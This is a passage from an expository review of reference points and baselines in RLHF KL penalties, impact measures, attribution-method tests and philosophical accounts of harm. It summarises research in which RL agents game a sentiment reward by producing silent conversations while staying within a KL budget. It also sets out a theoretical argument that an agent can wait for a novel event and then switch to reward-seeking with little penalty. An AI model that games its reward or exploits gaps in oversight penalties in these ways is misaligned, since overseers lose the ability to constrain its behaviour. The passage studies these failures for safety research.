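Resets helped in three of the four models, by 8 to 16 points. No fixed β that the researchers tried matched resets on Pythia 1B, although a lower β should have done as well if resets worked only by weakening the penalty. The researchers also tried a schedule that kept the original reference but weakened the penalty, using β/2 in the second round, β/3 in the third and so on. By the formula above, this schedule has the same best policy as resets in every round. It beat a constant β but did not beat resets.

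Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path that training takes. At the start of each round, the reward and the gradient both grew quickly. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank, small changes to the model's parameters affected the reward less, and the reward model scored current replies more accurately. A reset at that point anchors the next round to a region where the reward model is fairly reliable. The weakening schedule loosens the tie to the original model but does nothing to keep training in that region. Consistent with this, longer rounds gave better results, though they took more compute.

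On a second task, following general instructions, resets did not clearly improve results. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, resets scored 17.4% and a fixed reference scored 16.9%. The scores were 27.1% and 27.6% at 1.5 billion parameters, and 49.2% and 52.8% at 3 billion. The researchers repeated the 1.5-billion experiment from scratch twice, which gave three reward models of different accuracy. With the most accurate one, resets scored 42.4% and the fixed reference 38.5%. With the other two, resets scored 0.5 and 2.8 points lower than the fixed reference. Three runs are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that resets help when the reward model is accurate around the new reference.

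### A rival explanation for resets

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give an explanation based on coverage (how readily a model produces the best replies) rather than on errors in the reward. They prove that ordinary policy-gradient training can make the best reply extremely rare even while the average reward rises.

Suppose the best reply earns 1 and has a probability of 0.1, a nearly-as-good reply earns 0.9 and has a probability of 0.8, and a bad reply earns 0 and has a probability of 0.1. The average reward is 0.82. With a learning rate of 1, one policy gradient step changes each reply's score by its probability times its reward minus the average. The best reply's score rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.82) = 0.018, but the second-best reply's rises by 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.82) = 0.064 because it is sampled far more often. After this step, the average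 reward has risen to 0.83, but the best reply's probability has fallen to 0.097. If this continues, training will rarely sample the best reply and will have few chances to learn from it.

In the worst case that Huang and colleagues construct, the number of steps needed to get within ε of the best reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε, even though the starting model gives the best reply at least a sixth of the time. A KL penalty with a fixed reference doesn't prevent this. A penalty weak enough to let the model get that close to the best reward starts pulling it back toward the reference only after the probability of the best reply has fallen almost to zero.

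With resets, the penalty can stay strong because each round only has to make a small improvement. The exact solution of a round multiplies the best reply's probability by the largest factor, so that reply never becomes less likely. Huang and colleagues prove that if each round's approximate solution is close enough to the exact one, the model stays at least half as likely as the starting model to give a best reply for most prompts. For a simplified version of a standard training method, the number of steps grows only as 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors. These guarantees assume that the reward is the true reward and a linear function of features the model already has.

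If resets work by preserving coverage, they should raise the proxy reward used in training, whereas if they work by keeping the reward model accurate, they can raise the true reward without raising the proxy. In the summarisation runs, resets and an equivalently weak fixed penalty reached similar proxy rewards, but resets led to a higher true reward. This favours Ackermann and colleagues' explanation, that resets keep the reward model accurate. Coverage is a more natural explanation for reasoning models whose answers are checked by a program, but the NVIDIA runs changed too many things at once to test it.

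### A circle of tuberculosis treatments

In medicine, the baseline moves whenever a new treatment becomes the standard of care. In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, Sawant and Stensrud use an invented example to show how this can go wrong. It is based on a set of dice in which each die usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first. Patients with latent tuberculosis can receive no treatment, weak antibiotics or strong antibiotics. Each of the six possible outcomes has a utility equal to its rank, from 1 for death to 6 for a cure without side effects.

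| Treatment | Outcomes | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 keep latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

The rule is to adopt a new treatment if it benefits at least as many patients as it harms, compared with the current standard. Trials give only a range for the share of patients who benefit or are harmed. Strong antibiotics benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients relative to no treatment, so they become the standard. Weak antibiotics benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 relative to strong ones, so they become the new standard. But weak antibiotics harm between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients relative to no treatment, so a hospital that applied the rule again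 would return to its original standard of no treatment.

Sawant and Stensrud recommend a definition they call interventionist harm, under which a treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the standard. Each treatment has a single expected utility, so these comparisons can't form a cycle. Here all three treatments have the same expected utility, so no switch is harmful. The definition also avoids guesses about how the same patient would have fared under two treatments.

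The ranking depends heavily on the utilities. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment comes last. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses. Interventionist harm also does not distinguish between harming patients and failing to help them.

### Does the circle survive a different measure?

The circle disappears if we compare every treatment with the same default. For each treatment, the table shows the percentage of patients who do better than they would under the default minus the percentage who do worse, assuming a patient's outcomes under different treatments are independent.

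| Default | None | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +17 | −39 |
| Strong | −17 | 0 | +17 |
| Weak | +39 | −17 | 0 |

Each row ranks the treatments consistently, but a different treatment comes first in each. The circle comes from using the top treatment in one row as the default for the next. Fixing the default removes the circle but lets whoever fixes it choose the treatment.

Counting the size of harms also stops the agent from switching in a circle, even if the default keeps moving. Since expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility, a harm-averse agent switches only if the gain in expected utility exceeds λ times the expected harm. Expected harm can't be negative, so every switch raises expected utility, and a series of switches can't lead back to the starting option. In the tuberculosis example, any switch would cause some harm without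 raising expected utility, so the agent would keep whichever treatment it started with.

Counting patients but giving extra weight to those harmed is a less reliable remedy. With independent outcomes, the circle remains unless each harmed patient counts for more than 1.4 benefited ones. The circle therefore requires a moving default and either a measure that ignores the size of harms or one that weights harms and benefits nearly equally.

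### What the three cases share

In all three cases, moving the baseline removes earlier changes from the comparison, so the open door, the drift from the original model and the treatment the hospital gave up two decisions ago no longer count. A series of steps that each look acceptable can therefore lead to a result that would be unacceptable compared with the starting point.

However, reference resets with a fixed reward can't produce the tuberculosis circle. The model could always stay at the current reference with no penalty, so the best policy of a round must raise the expected reward by at least β times its KL divergence from that reference. As with the harm-averse agent, every move is upwards. Resets can still lead steadily towards a reply that the reward model overrates. A circle could return if the reward were instead the share of comparisons that a new reply wins against the current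 model's replies, because that share doesn't reflect how much better or worse each reply is.

The robot's reason for locking its arm also doesn't arise in a standard round of RLHF, because the reference stays the same throughout the round and the objective doesn't reward influencing the next round.

The most important consideration is whether the new baseline has been checked. A stepwise baseline incorporates the open door without any evidence that leaving it open was acceptable. A reset can incorporate drift that the reward model judges accurately, and the summarisation results suggest that this can be better than staying tied to the original model. Before a reset, developers could have people score a sample of the current model's replies and see whether the reward model agrees. If it doesn't, they should keep the old reference or repair the reward model before resetting.

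## What happens when the baseline lies outside familiar cases

Many baselines are out of distribution, meaning that they are unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's response to them is unreliable. For example, an all-black image can stand in for missing information, but a classifier's training photographs rarely include one. A reference policy trained on human conversations also has to assign probabilities in conversations that no human ever had. Scoring a model's replies to familiar prompts doesn't show how it will behave on very different ones. An inaction baseline can be unreliable for a different reason, because nobody can forecast the world it describes.

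### Grading attribution methods with unrealistic images

Researchers often grade attribution methods much as the Distill article graded baselines, by replacing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the classifier's output falls. The replacement values are also a baseline. In the Deletion test, researchers replace pixels in steps, starting with the highest-scoring, and add up the output after each step, so a low total is good. The Insertion test starts from an image of only baseline values and restores the real pixels in the same order, so a high total is good.

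In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran these tests on more than 15 attribution methods, using 11 baselines. Their main classifier was ResNet50, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photos. Some baselines filled the removed area with a single value, such as zero or the dataset's average colour, and others filled it with random noise. The rest shuffled the pixels or scrambled the image's spatial frequencies. Changing the baseline altered the Deletion rankings so much that a researcher could favour a method by choosing a suitable baseline. These rankings were just as unstable for a second classifier with a different design.

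Insertion gave steadier rankings, but this was because, on average, 80% of its score came from steps at which the image was out of distribution. Most of the Deletion score came from fairly realistic images. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of baseline values, so it rewards any method that quickly restores something recognisable. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the Deletion score from the Insertion score, which had looked more stable in a smaller test. Picard and colleagues tested 12 methods with 10 baselines and found that this ranking also changed with the baseline.

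The best method depends on the baseline even in a linear model, where each pixel xᵢ has a weight wᵢ, so unrealistic images can't be the whole explanation. If the baseline is zero, removing a pixel lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ. Methods that rank pixels by this product, such as integrated gradients with a zero baseline, therefore get the lowest Deletion score. If the baseline adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel, the output changes by wᵢ/2 on average, so only the weight matters.

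Picard and colleagues conclude that saliency, which ranks pixels by their gradient, is then the best method. Their proof has a sign error. Adding noise to a pixel with a positive weight raises the output, so the Deletion score is lowest when noise is added to the pixels with the smallest weights first, the reverse of saliency's order. Their main point, that the best order depends on the baseline, still holds.

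Replacing pixels with noise instead of zeros, as in the experiments, can change which pixel should be removed first, even in a linear model. Suppose two pixels have values of 0.4 and 0.7 and weights of 2 and 1. Setting them to zero lowers the output by 0.8 and 0.7, so the first pixel should be removed first. Replacing them with noise that averages 0.5 raises the output by an average of 0.2 for the first pixel and lowers it by an average of 0.2 for the second, so the second should be removed first. A linear model applies the same formula to every image, so unfamiliar inputs don't cause this reversal.

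### Removing information without making a strange image

Picard and colleagues want a baseline to remove information while keeping the image realistic to the network. They measured information removal by how far the classifier's outputs fell as the baseline replaced more of the image, and realism by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal features. Among the existing baselines, those that removed more information also pushed the image further from the training data. Many still didn't remove all the information. For example, ResNet50 often confidently predicted a class for an image containing only baseline values.

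An image generator could fill the removed region with something realistic, but this can restore the information that the test is meant to remove. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and an attribution method correctly marks the snow as important. If the generator replaces the removed snow with more snow, the classifier's output hardly changes, and the method scores poorly despite being correct.

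Picard and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline that depends on the model but not on the image being explained. They adjust an artificial image until the activations feeding into the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, so that the output comes almost entirely from that layer's constant terms. To keep the image natural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average and change only its phase. These images look very different from one network to another, because networks differ in which images bring those activations close to zero. This baseline offered a better trade-off than the existing ones.

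A better trade-off doesn't show that the baseline ranks attribution methods correctly. Testing that would require a network whose important pixels are known in advance, like the digit classifier that learned to read the answer from one corner of the image. The method also treats zero activation as no information, but zero can be an unfamiliar value too. In one steering experiment, setting a model's activations to zero along a single direction turned its output into nonsense.

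### Teaching a model what "missing" means

Another solution is to train the model on inputs with missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does this with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs.

An ordinary language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, so it never learns a signal that marks a token as missing. Replacing a word with zeros gives the model an input it has never seen, and if a researcher substitutes another word instead, the model treats it as real content.

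Steerling-8B was trained to restore masked tokens. For each training passage, the procedure picks a noise level between 0 and 1 and uses it as the probability of replacing each token with a special mask token. Training therefore exposes the model to masks at every position and in almost any number. Madsen and colleagues argue that the model learns a representation of "no information at this position", so replacing a word with a mask no longer creates an unfamiliar input.

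Developers must decide to do this before training, so it doesn't help explain the many models trained only on complete text. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Masking was only one part of its design, so we can't tell from this comparison how masking alone affected performance.

A researcher using a familiar baseline must also decide what "missing" should mean. A model trained to restore hidden words responds to a mask by inferring the word from its context. If a text mentions both Paris and the Eiffel Tower, masking "Paris" may hardly affect the next word, since the model can infer the city from the tower. "Paris" would then get a low score even if the model relied on the word when it was visible.

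### When the reference only predicts a trusted person

A reference policy is usually a model trained to predict what people would write. Even if those people are trustworthy, the model's predictions about them can be wrong. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why a KL penalty may then fail to make a capable agent behave like those people.

Part of the problem is the order of the distributions in the KL divergence. Training a predictor keeps KL(trusted ‖ predictor) small, and the penalty keeps KL(agent ‖ predictor) small, but together these don't limit KL(agent ‖ trusted), which is what matters for safety. Suppose the trusted people never do some harmful thing, but the predictor gives it a probability of 1%. KL(trusted ‖ predictor) is only about 0.01, so the predictor looks excellent. An agent that also does the harmful thing 1% of the time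 matches the predictor exactly, so its penalty is zero even though KL(agent ‖ trusted) is infinite.

More data might seem to solve this, since a predictor that had seen enough behaviour would give the harmful action a tiny probability. Cohen and colleagues argue that new situations prevent this. They study an idealised predictor that considers every possible program for how people behave. It gives shorter programs more weight, so each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight. The argument then goes as follows:

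1. Take any program that fits everything people have done so far, and a simple event that has never happened.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until the event, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. This may need only a little extra code, because "choose the actions with the highest total reward" is a short instruction.
3. The two programs have made the same predictions so far, so no amount of past data can favour one over the other. If the second is Δ bits longer, its weight is still 2^−Δ times that of the first.
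4. When the event happens, the predictor must therefore give the switch to reward-seeking a probability of roughly 2^−Δ, even if no person would ever make it.
5. An agent can wait for the event and then switch. It pays for the switch in its first few actions. After that, the second program fits the history better than the first, so the predictor expects more of the same and the agent pays almost nothing to continue.

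If the switch takes 20 extra bits, the predictor gives it a probability of about one in a million. The agent's total KL penalty over the rest of its lifetime is then at most about ln(2²⁰), or 13.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

The only effect of more training data is to cover more of the simple events, so that the next new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this description length grows extremely slowly. They compare the problem to that of self-driving car developers, who have enormous datasets and still keep encountering road conditions that aren't in them.

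### An agent that learned to say nothing

No computer can run the idealised predictor, so Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the reference policy. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation, instead of setting a penalty weight.

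The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and many quick, silent turns add up to a high reward. They used most of their KL budget on the first few empty lines. By then the conversation looked like one in which nobody speaks, so Mixtral predicted more silence and the agents could continue with almost no further divergence. With a budget of 20 nats, they also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that, and the student still spoke at times.

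If a policy always does something that its reference does in only one of 22,000 conversations, its divergence from the reference is about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but was more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the model had learned to predict. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts and judged the untrained model better than the 10-nat agents 84.7% of the time and better than the 20-nat agents 88.7% of the time.

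In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agents had less divergence available per token, but they didn't behave more normally. The share of empty lines stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. Developers who track only the average divergence per token could therefore miss a change in behavior.

The results come from three agents for each budget, after the researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat agent that had learned too little. They support the claim that it takes little KL divergence for an agent to push a predictor into a simple pattern that people would avoid. The proof also depends on the claim that the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple, which these results don't test.

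### Using the most cautious plausible prediction

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Their reference would keep a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and give each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns it.

Suppose two hypotheses about a driver remain plausible: the driver brakes with probability 0.9 and swerves with probability 0.1, or brakes with probability 0.6 and swerves with probability 0.4. A cautious reference policy uses the lower probability for each action, so it brakes with probability 0.6, swerves with probability 0.1, and defers to the driver with the remaining 0.3. If one of the hypotheses is correct, the reference gives no action a higher probability than the real driver would. A KL penalty towards this reference is then at least as strict as a penalty towards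 the driver. If the set instead included a correct hypothesis that the driver never swerves, the reference would give swerving a probability of zero, and no reward could offset the penalty for swerving.

In theory, the need for help fades over time, but nobody has a workable way to build such a reference for a language model, so the proposal has no experimental support. Several models trained separately could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility. They also accept that an agent this cautious would give up some of what a superhuman system could achieve.

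### Worlds where every action changes everything

A better predictor would have made the reference policy safer, but it can make an impact penalty worse. Lindner and colleagues consider chaotic environments, in which tiny disturbances grow until the whole state is different. A disturbance of one part in a billion that doubles every day reaches full size in about a month. An agent that takes a step instead of standing still might therefore change the weather everywhere a few weeks later.

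Both the inaction baseline and the stepwise baseline with rollouts would then make almost any action count as an enormous change. If the penalty is heavy, the agent does nothing. If the designer lowers the weight until the agent acts, the penalty may no longer deter it from causing real damage, because a hurricane is penalized about as much as any other change in the weather. Lindner and colleagues note that this matters most when ordinary actions, such as moving, have these effects. If only an action like firing a weapon had them, a heavy penalty on it would interfere with few tasks.

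The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at prediction. An agent with an excellent physics model foresees the change in the weather and so sees a reason to stand still, which a less capable agent would miss. Describing the world more coarsely helps only a little, because even a coarse description includes the weather.

Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of single histories, an idea they take from Armstrong and Levinstein. Suppose it will rain in Dhaka on a certain day if the agent stands still and stay dry if it takes a step. Comparing the two histories counts the change in weather as an effect of the step. But many other small disturbances will affect the weather by then. If we average over them, the chance of rain might be 30% whether or not the agent moves, so the step has no measurable impact. An action that raised the chance to 60% would still count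 as an impact.

Nobody had built an impact penalty on this idea when they wrote, although attainable utility partly implements it, because it is an expected reward and so already averages over chance. The designer still has to decide what to average over. An agent that knew every relevant disturbance would again be comparing two single histories.

### Harm in a world with real chance

If the world is chaotic but deterministic, there is a fact about what would have happened, even if nobody can work it out. Pitcovski and Peet (2022) argue in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value* that if physics involves real chance, there is often no such fact, and that this undermines the counterfactual comparative account of harm.

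On the standard theory, "if I had let go of the ball, it would have fallen" is true only if the ball falls in all the possible worlds closest to ours. These worlds match ours until just before the release and obey the same laws afterwards. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, there is a tiny chance that a released ball stays in the air. If so, it stays in the air in at least one of the closest worlds, and the sentence isn't true. The same argument implies that most everyday counterfactuals are false. Few philosophers accept this conclusion, as Boylan notes in *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism*, but the argument is hard to block.

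Suppose someone dies at 20, and we measure the harm by comparing her death with the closest worlds where she survives. In most of them, the rest of her life is worth 2, 4 or 6. In one, a freak event damages the pain centre of her brain and the rest of her life is worth −10. Her death might then have harmed her by as much as 6 or benefited her by as much as 10, and nothing determines which.

One reply is to ignore the freak worlds, either by counting only what happens in most of the closest worlds or by changing what counts as close. Williams (2007) does the latter in *Chances, Counterfactuals, and Similarity*. On his account, highly untypical events make a world more distant, so her death is clearly a harm.

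Pitcovski and Peet object that this goes wrong when the freak event happens. In their example, a person's life is heading for a total value of −100, and a process has begun that would raise it to 150. Some event stops the process but also makes possible an extraordinary stroke of luck, and the life ends up worth 200. The event was a benefit of 50, because the life would have been worth 150 without it. Now suppose the event hadn't happened. In the worlds closest to that one where it does happen, the luck doesn't occur and the life is worth −100. The event's absence would therefore have been a benefit of 250. So its absence would have benefited the person more than the event did, even though their life would have been worth 150 instead of 200.

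The luck can come from a lottery as well as from quantum physics. In December 2020, South Africa's national lottery drew 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and 20 people had the winning ticket. Pitcovski and Peet think the best option is to reject the counterfactual account, but they know of no other account that explains why death harms people.

The harm formula of Richens and colleagues suggests a better reply. It weights outcomes by probability, so a one-in-a-billion disaster barely affects the expected harm of a death. It also holds the random factors fixed, so the luck in the example would occur whenever the event did. The contradiction disappears because the life is then worth 200 with the event and 150 without it, whichever case we start from.

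This approach has to assume that the same chance outcome would have occurred if the event had happened in the other world. If that outcome was truly random, no experiment could confirm the assumption. The dose study relied on a similar assumption.

An agent deciding what to do doesn't need that assumption. Before the event, the stroke of luck is so unlikely that the expected value is about −100 with the event and 150 without it. The agent should therefore prevent the event, and this decision isn't wrong just because the event later turned out well.

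### Which of these are the same problem

The strange baseline image, the predictive reference policy and ablation values that insert false signals all raise the same problem. In each case, a learned model has to handle an input for which its training didn't determine the right response. The problem is more serious for KL penalties, because reinforcement learning searches for the reference's errors. If a classifier misclassified one in 22,000 plausible baselines, a researcher who chose a baseline without looking for errors would almost certainly miss the error, but the agents in the teaching experiment found behaviour about that rare and repeated it.

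Chaos and chance raise problems that resemble this one, but training can't remove them. Masked training made missing words familiar to Steerling-8B. In a chaotic world, however, a more accurate forecast makes the inaction baseline less useful, and no amount of data can determine how a truly random event would have gone. Comparing probabilities helps with both problems, at least for an agent choosing in advance. It doesn't make an unfamiliar baseline reliable, because a classifier that misclassifies one noise image may misclassify all of them, and averaging its outputs won't correct a shared error.
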